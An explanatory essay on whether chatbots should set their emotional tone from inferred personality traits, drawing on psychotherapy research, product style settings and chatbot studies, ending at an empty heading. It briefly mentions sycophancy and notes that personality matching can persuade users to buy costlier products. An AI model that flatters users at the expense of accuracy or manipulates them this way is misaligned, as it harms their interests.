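# Should language models tailor their emotional style to inferred personality traits?

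## What it means to tailor emotional style to personality

The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can guess at a user's personality from the way the user writes. A company could have its chatbot act on that guess by offering more comfort to people who seem anxious and being blunter with people who seem hard to upset. Psychotherapy researchers spent decades studying a similar idea, that clients do better when their treatment suits their traits. Whether chatbots should work this way is disputed.

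Suppose a user writes one evening, "I fell apart in my presentation today. Everyone at work must know by now that I can't do this job." One good reply reassures: "That sounds awful. Capable people give bad presentations too, and one bad presentation is weak evidence about whether you can do the job. I hope you can go easy on yourself tonight." Another good reply challenges: "One bad presentation is weak evidence about whether you can do the job, and you're assuming you know what everyone thinks. What did anyone actually say? You could ask a colleague tomorrow." Both replies make the same point about the evidence but respond differently to the distress, so the model needs some basis for choosing between them.

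### Style, trait and state

Emotional style is how a reply handles feeling, including how warm, reassuring, enthusiastic and direct it is, and how readily it challenges the user. It doesn't include the reply's factual content. Amazon builds each of the four ready-made personalities for its Alexa+ voice assistant from five scales: expressiveness (concise to verbose), emotional openness (reserved to enthusiastic), formality, directness (diplomatic to blunt) and humor. Emotional openness and directness are part of emotional style, while length and formality mostly aren't. Humor is part of it in some cases, such as teasing a frightened person, but not in others, such as a pun in a recipe.

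In practice, changing a model's emotional style can also change the content of its answers. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates the warmth setting with two answers to a request for job-interview tips. The low-warmth answer covers company research, practiced responses, relevant examples, questions about the role and a check on logistics. The high-warmth answer opens with "You've got this" and leaves out the company research and logistics. OpenAI promises that the low setting keeps answers as long and complete as before, but makes no such promise for the high setting. Leaving out those tips does little harm, but warmth can also bias a model's judgments. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI says it can separate warmth from sycophancy. In Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*,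 a company spokesperson said it can "train and test these behaviors independently", so that a friendlier model need not be more agreeable.

A trait is a lasting tendency in how a person thinks, feels and acts. A state is how the person feels or acts now, which may differ from their usual tendency. For example, someone who rarely worries may be anxious before surgery.

The standard model of personality, the Big Five, places people on five scales. Openness is a taste for new ideas, art and unfamiliar experience. Conscientiousness is a tendency to be organized, dependable and persistent; extraversion, to be sociable, assertive and lively; and agreeableness, to be kind, trusting and cooperative. Neuroticism is a tendency to feel worry, sadness, anger and other unpleasant emotions easily and often. Most people score somewhere in the middle, so "anxious people" and "calm people" are only shorthand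 for those who score higher or lower on neuroticism.

The message about the presentation is good evidence that the user is upset tonight, but that is a state, and the message is poor evidence of a trait because plenty of people who are usually calm would write the same thing after the same afternoon.

### Four grounds for adapting a reply

A chatbot might choose the challenging reply for any of four reasons. The user may have selected a blunt style in the settings weeks earlier. The user may have asked for bluntness in the conversation itself, by adding "don't comfort me, just tell me if I'm being irrational." The user's current state may call for it, if the messages show someone already arguing with the gloomy thought and looking for help in beating it. Or the system may have inferred, from months of chats about other things, that the user is resilient and that resilient people do better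 with a push.

Trait tailoring means choosing an emotional style based on a guess about the user's traits, which the user has not stated. Only this practice is in dispute here. A style setting and an explicit request are both stated preferences, and following them raises few objections as long as the facts in the reply don't change. Adapting to the user's present state is also uncontroversial, since a reply that ignored visible panic would be bad by any standard.

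The lines between requests, settings, states and traits sometimes blur. When OpenAI widened its style options in late 2025, IT Brief UK reported that ChatGPT might offer to update a user's settings when it detected a request for a certain tone. That turns a request into a setting, though both still come from the user's own wish. The shift from state to trait is harder to notice. A system that notices a user's worry one day has read a state. If it records ten such worries over a winter and starts to treat the user as an anxious person, it has inferred a trait, even though each step seemed minor.

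Knowing a user's trait, however accurately, is also not enough to choose an emotional style. A user who writes "I've always been a worrier" has stated the trait but hasn't said how they want the model to respond. Some worriers want comfort, and others are tired of it. To choose a style based on the trait, a designer needs evidence that the trait changes which reply works better.

### When a trait helps to choose a style

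Imagine an experiment. Researchers sort people into anxious and calm with a questionnaire, then assign half of each group at random to a chatbot that reassures and half to a chatbot that challenges. A week later everyone rates how much the conversations helped, from 0 to 10. Suppose the average ratings (invented, like all the numbers in this example) look like this:

| | Reassuring replies | Challenging replies |
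|---|---|---|
| Anxious people | 6 | 5 |
| Calm people | 8 | 7 |

Calm people score two points higher than anxious people whichever chatbot they use, so the trait predicts how well people do. But it doesn't help in choosing a style, because both groups score one point higher with reassurance. A chatbot that reassured everyone would do as well as one that tailored its style using a perfect personality test.

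Now suppose the ratings had come out this way:

| | Reassuring replies | Challenging replies |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious people | 7 | 5 |
| Calm people | 6 | 8 |

Reassurance is better by two points for anxious people and worse by two points for calm people, so it helps to know which people are anxious. When the difference between two treatments depends on a trait, the pattern is called a trait-by-treatment interaction, or an aptitude-treatment interaction in older literature. Its size is the difference in one group minus the difference in the other. Here that is (7 − 5) − (6 − 8) = 4. When reassurance is better by one point in both groups, it is (6 − 5) − (8 − 7) = 0, so there is no interaction.

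The same ratings can be used to calculate how much knowing the trait helps. If half of all users are anxious and half are calm, then in the reversed case using either style for everyone gives an average rating of 6.5, while giving each group its better style gives 7.5. Perfect knowledge of the trait therefore raises the average by one point. Imperfect knowledge raises it less, because people who get the wrong style average only 5.5. A chatbot that classified 70% of each group correctly would average 0.7 × 7.5 + 0.3 × 5.5 = 6.9, and one that guessed at random would average 6.5. Trait tailoring therefore needs both a real reversal of some size and a reasonably accurate reading of the trait, and weakness in either reduces the gain from the other.

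An interaction between trait and style does not by itself justify tailoring. If reassurance beat challenge by three points among anxious people and by one point among calm people, the difference would depend on the trait, which satisfies the definition of an interaction, but reassurance would still be the better choice for everyone. The trait would matter to the decision only if reassurance had a drawback, such as encouraging people to rely on the chatbot, that outweighed a one-point advantage but not a three-point one.

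Clinical researchers distinguish prognostic traits, which predict who does well, from prescriptive traits, which predict which treatment works better for whom. The two are easy to confuse, partly because prognostic findings are so easy to get by giving everyone the same treatment and seeing who improves. Such studies can't show whether the better treatment for some people is worse for others, because nobody received an alternative. Similarly, a company that found its anxious users gave their chats lower ratings still wouldn't know what tone to take with them. To find prescriptive traits, therapy trials such as Project MATCH, a large American study of treatments for alcohol problems, compared several treatments.

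### What the products offer

Style controls in today's assistants rely mainly on the user's choices. In November 2025, alongside its GPT-5.1 model, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's menu of preset styles to eight, which VentureBeat listed as Default, Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid, Quirky, Cynical and Nerdy. Fidji Simo, the company's chief executive of applications, explained that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs". Trait tailoring starts from the same premise, but OpenAI responded to it by letting users pick a style from a menu.

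On December 19, 2025, OpenAI added finer controls to ChatGPT for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and the use of headers and lists, each of which can be set to More, Default or Less. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* says the change was probably a response to the outcry earlier that year, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and many users found it less friendly.

Both sets of controls were still available in late 2026. In October, *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) described both and listed Default plus six other styles. Nerdy was gone. The warmth and enthusiasm options were unchanged at the start of December.

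OpenAI gives sample answers in all seven preset styles to a user who worries because someone read their message an hour ago and hasn't replied. The user asks, "Am I overthinking this?" The Efficient answer begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly one says the user is probably overthinking but that this is "not a moral failing", and the Cynical one says people "ghost their own laundry longer than that". None of the seven treats the silence as bad news. The answers differ about as much as the two replies about the presentation, and OpenAI lets the user choose the style. It recommends styles by task and taste, with Candid for gut checks on a plan, Efficient for troubleshooting, and Friendly for people who want a sounding board. It doesn't recommend styles based on personality traits such as anxiety.

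OpenAI warns that instructions in a conversation can adjust the behavior of a user's chosen preset, and that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious and professional replies, can override it. Komando tells readers who want blunter answers to ask ChatGPT what it remembers about how they like to be spoken to, and to delete anything that calls for a softer tone. ChatGPT's tone may therefore already come from a saved note that the user has forgotten or never saw.

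Other assistants offer similar options. Alexa+ users can choose Brief, Chill, Sweet or Sassy and switch at any time. Amazon said in its announcement that a truly personal assistant should adapt to match each person's communication style, but customers choose the style themselves. El Plural's *Cómo cambiar la personalidad de tu IA* (2026), a Spanish guide from June, found that users could adjust eight major assistants through some mix of settings, standing instructions and well-written prompts. Vonk's *Which AI assistant?* (2026) reports that by September, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had standing instructions and some form of memory across conversations.

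The marketing comes closest to personality when it promotes memory. Gaertner (2026) collected the slogans in *A Durable Synthesis of You*. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that the company's Copilot assistant "remembers not just what you said, but who you are", and by the end of that month Meta was promoting its AI app as "built to get to know you". The product descriptions are more modest. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes remembering "relevant preferences and details" and never mentions setting a tone based on an inferred personality. When Google let Gemini draw on users' emails and photos in January 2026, Fortune (2026) described the benefits as answers that took account of a user's context and preferences, and did not mention emotional style.

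Real Talk, a conversation mode in Copilot, was probably the closest a major assistant had come to tailoring its style to personality traits. Suleyman (2025), in *Human-centered AI*, introduced it to American users in October 2025 as a style that "challenges assumptions with care" and "adapts to your vibe". When Microsoft released it worldwide in January 2026, Windows Latest (2026) found that it drew on past conversations and knowledge of the user. It also selected a writing style and a level of "depth" at the start of each conversation. When the tester sent only a wave, it selected "Compressed" depth and a casual style. Users could read the model's reasoning, and a tester who asked about AI taking over humanity saw the model assessing "what kind of person I am" before replying. Microsoft had shut the mode down by March 2026, and Windows Latest reported its explanation that Real Talk had always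 been an experiment whose lessons would be applied to Copilot more broadly.

This evidence is only suggestive. One journalist's brief look at a model's reasoning doesn't establish that the guess changed the tone, and a "vibe" sounds more like a temporary state than a personality trait. Microsoft never explained what the depth levels meant.

As of December 2026, no major assistant appears to advertise that it sets its tone from inferred personality. This could still happen unannounced, even if no designer wrote a rule for it, because a model that receives a summary of someone's past chats along with the latest message can shift its tone in response. Stored memories can supply the necessary information. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026) describes a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's stored memories held psychological detail about users.

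### Three views

There are three competing positions on how a chatbot should set its emotional style. The first is that it should tailor its style to the personality traits it infers, because people differ in what helps them and often can't say, or don't think to say, what that is. The second is that it should follow the moment and the user's stated wishes, which psychologists call responsiveness, and should not choose a tone by personality type. The third is that it should keep the same steady character with every user, kind to those in distress and honest with all, and hold no personality profile (a stored record of traits it has inferred about a user).

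## The case for tailoring to inferred traits

Supporters of trait tailoring point out that people differ in what comforts them. The user who fell apart in a presentation might find "I hope you can go easy on yourself tonight" soothing or patronizing. If a chatbot is trained to reassure everyone, users who find reassurance patronizing will get the wrong reply whenever they are upset, and training it to challenge everyone would fail the other users just as often. Therapists take such differences seriously. *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* (Besser and Zeigler-Hill, 2026) describes a questionnaire that asks clients, among other things, whether they want warm support or focused challenge, a question that would be unnecessary if all clients gave the same answer.

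A settings menu helps only people who know what to pick. People in distress rarely think about tone, and someone who has never had a blunt friend can't easily know whether bluntness would help. In *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care*, Ahmad, Siemon and colleagues (2022) criticized three well-known therapy chatbots, Woebot, Wysa and Tess, for giving every user the same fixed personality, whereas a psychotherapist observes clients and adapts to them. In *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth*, some participants wanted the chatbot to control its own personalization, while others wanted to control it themselves or share control.

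A language model can also change its style when one sentence in its instructions changes, whereas a human therapist may need years to become good at a second style. Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Behavior-Adaptive Conversational Agents*, argue that human coaches adjust their role and tone as they go, and that chatbots should too. They propose that a chatbot choose a role, such as coach or tutor, and how strongly to express its personality. For example, it would tone down its extraversion for introverted users. However, most of their reasons concern the task and its urgency, and those reasons would justify adapting to the situation without guessing the user's traits.

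The best reason to infer traits, rather than respond only to the current message, is that one message often reveals very little. When a user types only "bad day", for example, their last two hundred messages may show how they usually take bad news. Because traits change slowly, a chatbot can accumulate evidence about them and might get the first reply right instead of the fifth. In Bovitz's *How AI Got A New And Improved Personality* (2025), Jonathan Gratch, who studies virtual humans at the University of Southern California, imagines agents that "adapt to you as they learn more about you over time". Gratch adds that matching someone's personality helps persuade them, whether to take their medication or to buy a more expensive car.

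This argument depends on traits predicting which style suits a person, and the fact that people want different things doesn't establish that. Besser and Zeigler-Hill tested almost exactly this question by randomly assigning 972 adults in Israel to read either a validating or a more directive, challenging response from a therapist to the same client. Readers of the validating response expected to feel more understood and less pushed around, and were more willing to continue. The study also measured two sides of narcissism: admiration, which is the pursuit of status through self-promotion, and rivalry, which is its defense through hostility. Both traits predicted how favorably people judged the therapist, but neither changed how much difference the style made. The experiment tested only these two traits, on people imagining a therapy session, so neuroticism or another trait might still predict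 which style suits a person.

### Paul's question and Beutler's rules

The idea of tailoring help to the individual is much older than chatbots. A treatment that works well on average can still fail a particular patient. In 1967 the psychologist Gordon Paul proposed that psychotherapy researchers stop asking whether therapy works in general and ask "what treatment, by whom, is most effective for this individual", with which problem and under what circumstances. *A process-based approach to cognitive behavioral therapy* still uses Paul's wording to define the aim of research on individual clients. The psychologist Donald Kiesler attacked what became known as the patient uniformity myth, which *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy* describes as the belief that everyone with the same diagnosis should receive the same type of treatment.

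Larry Beutler, an American clinical psychologist, spent decades turning Paul's question into rules a therapist could use. In his theory, systematic treatment selection, the therapist looks past labels such as cognitive therapy and considers how directive the therapist is, whether the work aims at insight or at symptoms, and how much emotion it stirs up. Beutler, Someah and colleagues (2016) describe how the theory developed in *Selecting the most appropriate treatment for each patient*. The team searched studies of depression, anxiety and substance abuse for client qualities that predicted change, and grouped them into four clusters: how badly the problem disrupts daily life, how the client copes with stress, how much the client resists direction, and how distressed the client is. They then wrote principles linking the client's qualities to the treatment's, with 18 for depression in 2000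 and, after a wider review, 61 by 2006.

Chyurlia, Tasca and Bissada (2019), in *An Integrative Approach to Clinical Decision-Making for Treating Patients With Binge-Eating Disorder*, apply two rules for matching therapy to a client's traits. Clients who respond to stress with withdrawal and self-blame should get therapy that builds insight, while impulsive clients who blame others should get practical skills. Clients high in reactance, a tendency to push back when told what to do, should get a less directive therapist, and compliant clients a more directive one. Meta-analyses have supported both rules. In their sample of 424 people with binge-eating disorder, the average patient was self-blaming and showed little resistance, so the researchers recommended directive treatment aimed at insight.

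A chatbot could apply this too. If it inferred that a user was high in reactance, it might drop the directive sentence "You could ask a colleague tomorrow" and keep the question "What did anyone actually say?"

Beutler's team cites a trial of three therapies for people with both depression and drug problems. The choice of therapy explained less than 10% of the variation in outcomes. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, a score for how well each client's traits fitted the treatment predicted who was still doing well six months later. But nobody had assigned clients to good or bad fits, so the well-fitted clients may have differed in other ways that helped them.

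Beutler and colleagues reply that randomized trials are the wrong standard because nobody can randomly assign a culture, a belief or a preference. They are right that these can't be assigned, but researchers can still run a proper test by measuring clients' coping styles and randomly assigning only the treatment, as in the imagined experiment with reassuring and challenging chatbots.

### How a personality-adaptive chatbot works

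Ahmad and colleagues wrote design principles for chatbots that infer a user's traits from language and adapt to them, and had psychologists and psychiatrists assess the principles. The experts found the idea promising, though they were judging a design rather than results from patients. A prototype that researchers described in August 2026 carries out the whole process. It runs on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and is based on the Zurich Model of Social Motivation, in which people seek to regulate their security (safety and reassurance), arousal (stimulation or calm) and affiliation (closeness or distance).

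After each user message, the system makes five separate requests to GPT-4, one for each Big Five trait. Each request asks the model to read the conversation so far and rate the user as high, low or neutral on that trait. The system records "high" or "low" only when the model's stated confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise leaves the trait neutral. It then looks up each trait that isn't neutral in a fixed table:

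| Trait | Need | Instruction if high | Instruction if low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Security | Offer extra comfort, acknowledge anxieties | Reinforce the user's stability and confidence |
| Openness | Arousal | Invite exploration and novelty | Keep to familiar topics |
| Extraversion | Arousal | Use an energetic, sociable tone | Be calm and low-key, leave room to reflect |
| Agreeableness | Affiliation | Be warm, empathetic and collaborative | Be neutral and matter-of-fact |
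| Conscientiousness | None in particular | Give organized, structured guidance | Be flexible and relaxed |

Finally, the system adds the selected instructions to its standing prompt, and GPT-4 writes the reply. Suppose the system has, after a few messages, rated the user with the failed presentation high in neuroticism, low in extraversion, high in conscientiousness and neutral on the other two traits. It would instruct GPT-4 to offer extra comfort, keep the tone quiet and give structured guidance. The reply might acknowledge how exposed the user must have felt and then suggest two small steps for the next morning. When instructions conflict, as they might for someone both anxious and eager for novelty, the system puts security ahead of stimulation. The process took an average of 2.3 seconds per turn.

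The table contains most of the theory, and it's the least tested part. The researchers call it a design choice, and their only check was that a co-author trained in psychology found the links plausible. The table also mixes two ideas about what people need. For some traits the chatbot resembles the user, so an extravert gets an energetic partner and a disagreeable person gets a cool one. But an anxious person gets comfort, which makes up for something the user lacks. Either idea could be right for any of the traits, and experiments with chatbots that mirror their users have had mixed results.

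The prototype also does not clearly distinguish traits from temporary states. Its test conversations lasted only six exchanges, so it could record a usually calm person as high in neuroticism because of one bad evening.

### The test in simulation

GPT-4 simulated all the users in the test, so no humans took part. It followed two extreme profiles, one emotionally stable and high in the other four traits, the other emotionally vulnerable and low in those four. Each profile had five personas, and each persona had one conversation with the adaptive assistant and one with a supportive assistant that had no instructions about personality. This produced 20 dialogues with 120 assistant turns, 60 from each assistant. A related model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored them.

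GPT-4 Turbo rated the adaptive assistant as addressing the user's personality needs on all 60 turns, compared with 5 of 60 for the ordinary assistant. The adaptive version also did better in all ten pairs of conversations. Both versions got full marks for emotional tone and nearly full marks for relevance. GPT-4 Turbo rated the overall reading of the user's personality as correct on 59 of 60 turns, but only 83.3% of the individual trait labels were right, with accuracy ranging from 100% for neuroticism to 65% for conscientiousness.

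The jump from 8.3% to 100% mainly confirms that the system follows its instructions, so it is weak evidence of a large benefit. The evaluator had each user's profile and checked whether the replies suited it, and only one of the two assistants had been instructed to produce such replies.

The researchers ran two further checks. In one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored the same replies without seeing the profiles or knowing which assistant had written which. It also favored the adaptive version, though it often disagreed with GPT-4 Turbo about individual replies. In the other, the researchers tried less extreme profiles, such as an "anxious achiever" and a "warm skeptic", and gave both assistants identical user messages. The system labeled traits correctly only 58.1% of the time, mostly because it left many of them neutral. Three models from different companies still favored the adaptive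 replies, but by a smaller margin.

These checks make it unlikely that the result was a quirk of one evaluator. But if judges prefer the adaptive replies without knowing the user's personality, and still prefer them when the system infers it poorly, the extra instructions may simply make replies more attentive, whoever the user is. The researchers could have tested this by shuffling the table so that anxious users got the instructions meant for calm ones, a test they list as future work.

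### Real chat logs and real observers

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy*, published in June, started from real people's conversations. Their raw material was 90,000 interactions from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. A language model read the memories extracted from each user's chats, inferred a personality, and wrote new messages in which that user might be looking for empathy. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer them. During training, a larger Qwen3 model drew up criteria suited to each user and scored the answers against them. For the hardest test, the researchers kept one cluster of personalities out of the training data. Two models scored the answers to those users from 1 to 5:

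| Version of the small model | Qwen3 as judge | DeepSeek as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 3.64 | 2.82 |
| Trained for empathy in general | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| Trained for personalized empathy | 4.34 | 3.32 |

Both judges scored the personalized version highest, though their scores for the same replies differ by about a point. By DeepSeek's scores, general empathy training accounts for 0.40 of the 0.50-point improvement. Qwen3's scores show a larger benefit from personalization, but Qwen3 also did the scoring during training, so the small model had been trained to write replies that Qwen3 scores highly.

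Zheng and colleagues ran a version of the shuffling test. When they gave the trained model another user's memories, its score from Qwen3 fell from 4.34 to 3.47. They interpret this as evidence that the model had learned to adapt its support to the individual. But memories contain facts as well as clues to personality, and a reply that mentions someone else's divorce deserves a low score whatever its tone. Removing the memories altogether is a more informative test, and it lowered the score only to 4.20. Without any information about the user's past, the model kept four-fifths of its improvement over the untrained model.

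A language model guessed the traits of the people in the chat logs, with no questionnaire to check the guesses against. Other models then judged which replies would have comforted these people, who took no part in the evaluation.

In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?*, Han, Kwon and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California had GPT control the words, gestures, face and voice of an animated man, who was either introverted or extraverted. In simulated negotiations, the extraverted agent used more than twice as many social words as the introverted one, and its language matched most of the patterns that psychologists have found in extraverts. Human observers could recognize the intended trait from the agent's behavior.

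That shows a model can perform a personality well enough for people to notice, which trait tailoring requires, but it doesn't show that anyone benefits. Bovitz reports that the goal was for agents to match their users' personalities, but in these experiments the researchers set the agent's personality in advance and asked observers to recognize it.

### What a trial with people would need

Simulation is a sensible first step because it can reveal with little effort that a detector misses conscientiousness or that two instructions clash, before anyone in distress uses the system. But it can't show whether a person would feel better the next day. GPT-4 was told to act like an anxious person, so it produced the signs that a language model has learned to associate with anxiety, and another model then judged whether the reply suited such a person. If both models share a mistaken assumption, for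 instance that anxious people always want comfort, the test will confirm it. In the invented example of ratings for reassurance and challenge, simulation would fill in the table from theory, but a designer needs the ratings real people would give.

The Zurich prototype's designers estimate that about 35 people, each trying both versions, would be enough to detect a moderate benefit, and about 92 would be enough to detect a smaller one. Even if the adaptive version did clearly better, the reason could be that its replies were more attentive in general. To find out whether the traits matter, the researchers would need to add a third version that follows instructions written for someone with the opposite personality. If people did just as well with that version, the chatbot would have no reason to infer their traits.

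## The case for following the moment and the user's stated wishes

Someone who lost their composure during a presentation may want comfort that evening and blunt questions the next morning. Their traits haven't changed, so a chatbot couldn't learn from a personality test that it should switch. Supporters of responsiveness think a trait label adds little, because most of what it could predict about someone's needs will become clear in the conversation if the chatbot pays attention and asks when it is unsure.

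What people want from a chatbot seems to change with the situation. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight personality sliders they could adjust during the conversation. The tasks included a stressful deadline, a nightmare, and a team project with an unhelpful teammate. People wanted a decent and engaged chatbot in every task, but their other preferences varied, and some people kept adjusting the sliders as they talked. However, the researchers invented the situations, and they recorded what people wanted rather than what helped them.

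### Responsiveness in psychotherapy

Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998), in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*, define responsiveness as behavior that changes with the emerging context, including what each person notices about the other. They contrast it with "ballistic" action, which follows a plan fixed at the start, whatever happens. A new therapist who blurts out a phrase from a treatment manual without noticing the client's state comes close to acting ballistically.

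Therapists adjust to their clients on time scales from months down to fractions of a second. They may choose a treatment to suit the client's problem and switch strategy when it isn't working. During a session, they decide when to raise a painful subject, and they may soften a word mid-sentence because the client has winced.

Stiles and colleagues illustrate the fastest kind with a recorded session. Rhoda, a student with anorexia, complained that her mother had gone away and left her to run the house. The therapist suggested that the mother was overreacting to Rhoda's claims of independence, much as Rhoda had stopped eating entirely when her family said she ate too much. Rhoda said nothing, then steered the conversation away from food. The therapist fumbled, toned the idea down, and finally agreed that nobody expects a student to run a whole house while going to school. In those few moments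 it had become clearer what Rhoda could bear to hear, though her personality hadn't changed.

This definition allows for traits, since a therapist can respond to a client's personality. Stiles and colleagues also count assigning clients to suitable treatments as responsiveness. Their view differs from trait tailoring mainly in that a responsive therapist treats any rule based on traits as a first guess, whereas trait tailoring settles the style before the user has said what is wrong.

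### How a good fit can hide an effect

Stiles and colleagues were trying to explain a puzzle. Therapists are convinced that certain things matter, such as interpretations or a client's expectations, yet researchers kept failing to link them to better outcomes. An invented example shows how therapists and researchers could both be right. Three clients need different amounts of reassurance, and a perceptive therapist gives each of them exactly the right amount:

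| Client | Reassurances needed | Reassurances given | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 10 points |
| Second | 5 | 5 | 10 points |
| Third | 8 | 8 | 10 points |

To find out whether reassurance helps, a researcher might check whether it correlates with improvement. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The calculation starts by multiplying each client's distance from the average amount of reassurance (−3, 0 and 3) by the same client's distance from the average improvement (0, 0 and 0), and the products add up to 0. In a real study, outcomes would also vary for unrelated reasons, and the correlation would come out near 0. The researcher would probably report that reassurance made no difference.

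Now suppose that a client improves by one point less for each missing or surplus reassurance. If the therapist had given everyone five, the clients would have improved by 7, 10 and 7 points, for an average of 8 instead of 10. The amount of reassurance did matter, but the correlation did not show it because the therapist had already allowed for the clients' differences.

Correlations can mislead in other ways too. If the clients who needed more reassurance also had more stubborn problems, the three clients might improve by 10, 8 and 6 points even with ideal care. The correlation would be −1, and reassurance would look harmful. Or suppose all three clients needed eight reassurances, but two had rushed therapists and got only two and five. The three would improve by 4, 7 and 10 points, giving a correlation of 1. Stiles and colleagues point out that a positive correlation like this reflects how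 much of the ingredient was lacking, not how important it is.

The example also shows that choosing one style per trait misses differences among people who share the trait. Suppose the original three clients, who needed two, five and eight reassurances, were all equally anxious. Giving each of them five would produce an average improvement of 8, compared with 5 for giving none, so knowing the trait helps a therapist who knows nothing else. But a therapist who watches each client can reach 10, and would gain nothing from being told that the clients are anxious. A trait label's usefulness therefore depends on how well the therapist or chatbot can read the person without it.

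Stiles and colleagues make a similar point about ethnicity, drawing on earlier work by Sue and Zane. A therapist who knows a client's culture can recognize that an averted gaze may mean respect instead of inattention. But the therapist can't infer from culture alone what this client needs, because people within any group differ, and a technique based on a group's supposed values may suit some of its members badly.

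Responsiveness also makes trait-by-treatment interactions harder to find, because therapists still adjust to their clients after random assignment. A therapist assigned to challenge clients may go gently with a fragile one. Stiles and colleagues cite a study of two manual-based therapies for depression in which therapists seem to have adjusted this way. In one therapy, they worked more on feelings and relationships with clients who tended to get overinvolved with other people. In the other, they worked more on thoughts and behavior with clients who kept their distance. The two kinds of client did about equally well in both therapies.

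A trial that finds no interaction is therefore ambiguous. The trait may not affect which style works, or the therapists may have compensated for a poor match. This makes the theory hard to refute, since it can explain almost any null result. Stiles and colleagues claim only that responsiveness may hide such effects, and they accept that some interactions are real, citing one that involves reactance. Chatbots could allow a cleaner test, because researchers can instruct a model to keep reassuring, or keep challenging, whatever the user says.

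### Feeling understood, valued and cared for

Relationship researchers study responsiveness by asking the person who receives the support. Perceived partner responsiveness is the belief that someone close understands, values and cares about who one really is. *Adult attachment and relationship satisfaction among young adults* (2026) describes a standard questionnaire for it, in which people rate 12 statements such as "My partner truly listens to me" from 1 to 7. According to research reviewed in *Spillover Effects When Taking Turns in Dyadic Coping*, people who see their partners as responsive when they share their troubles feel better, more secure and closer to them. People who get less responsiveness than they want feel worse and are less satisfied with the relationship.

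People usually call much of this feeling heard. *Feeling heard*, a review across several fields, found that researchers had rarely studied the idea under that name, and that the nearest equivalent in work on close relationships was perceived responsiveness.

Supporters of trait tailoring could also cite some of this research. The definition refers to a person's core self, not only their current mood, and old friends are often comforting because they know what someone is like. But the questionnaire measures whether people feel known, which a partner can achieve by listening well. It doesn't measure whether the partner has an accurate picture of their personality or uses one to choose a tone.

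### Whether AI replies make people feel heard

Chatbots do well on this measure, at least in short exchanges. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), people compared clearly labeled replies from AI and from crisis-line workers. They rated the AI replies as more compassionate, by 3.91 to 3.41 on average, and more responsive, a score that combined understanding, validation and care. But the raters were onlookers, and a reply that sounds caring to them might not comfort the person it addresses.

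In the last of four studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose, for each, whether they wanted an empathetic reply from a human or an AI. They chose a human 58% of the time. They then received real replies to up to two of the situations, from GPT-4o or from a stranger online. The AI replies made people feel slightly more heard, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

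People rated AI replies only for situations in which they had asked for AI, and human replies only where they had asked for a human, so differences between the situations may have affected the ratings. Wenger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that avoided this problem by assigning people at random to AI or human replies. The AI replies still made people feel more heard, although telling people that a reply came from an AI weakened the effect.

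Knowing that the partner is an AI matters in longer exchanges too. In Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller's (2026) *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, people answered personal questions and received replies from a person or a chatbot. Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* reports that, across two studies with 492 participants, people felt closest when they didn't know they were talking to a chatbot. Users of ChatGPT or Claude know they are talking to an AI, so they may feel less close than those participants did.

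PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* describes experiments on why people feel close to chatbots. People who shared more about themselves felt more connected to the chatbot, and this link was mostly explained by how responsive they thought it was. Relationship researchers find the same pattern between people.

None of these chatbots needed a personality profile, though it's less clear whether they needed to be responsive in the 1998 sense. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. The replies came from three AI models and from people with a background in psychology. Readers rated the AI replies more empathic, at about 4.2 on average against 3.7 for the human replies. The researchers then labeled each phrase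 by its purpose, such as paraphrasing what the person had said, validating a feeling or giving advice.

Most of the AI replies had the same structure. They opened by paraphrasing and validating, moved on to advice and information, and then alternated between encouragement and more advice. This template matched 83% to 90% of the AI replies but only 40% of the human ones. In a second set, with newer models and popular comments by Reddit users, it matched 60% to 83% of the AI replies and 6% of the human ones. In the first set, the models asked a question to understand the person better in only about 1% to 11% of replies.

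Each reply referred to what the person had written, but the models took much the same approach whether someone was in trouble at work or in a relationship. Gueorguieva and colleagues regard this as a degree of insensitivity to context. People can evidently find replies highly empathic even when their structure hardly varies. High ratings for AI empathy are therefore weak evidence of responsiveness, and they are equally consistent with the view that a single, kind manner suits nearly everyone.

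The study is limited because it used single replies from models that companies have since replaced, and a model that gets only one turn has little reason to ask questions. A responsive reply to the user with the failed presentation might be a short question such as "Do you want to vent, or work out what people actually thought?" Readers might rate that question low on empathy, but the user's answer would determine which reply to write next.

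### Whether following preferences improves outcomes

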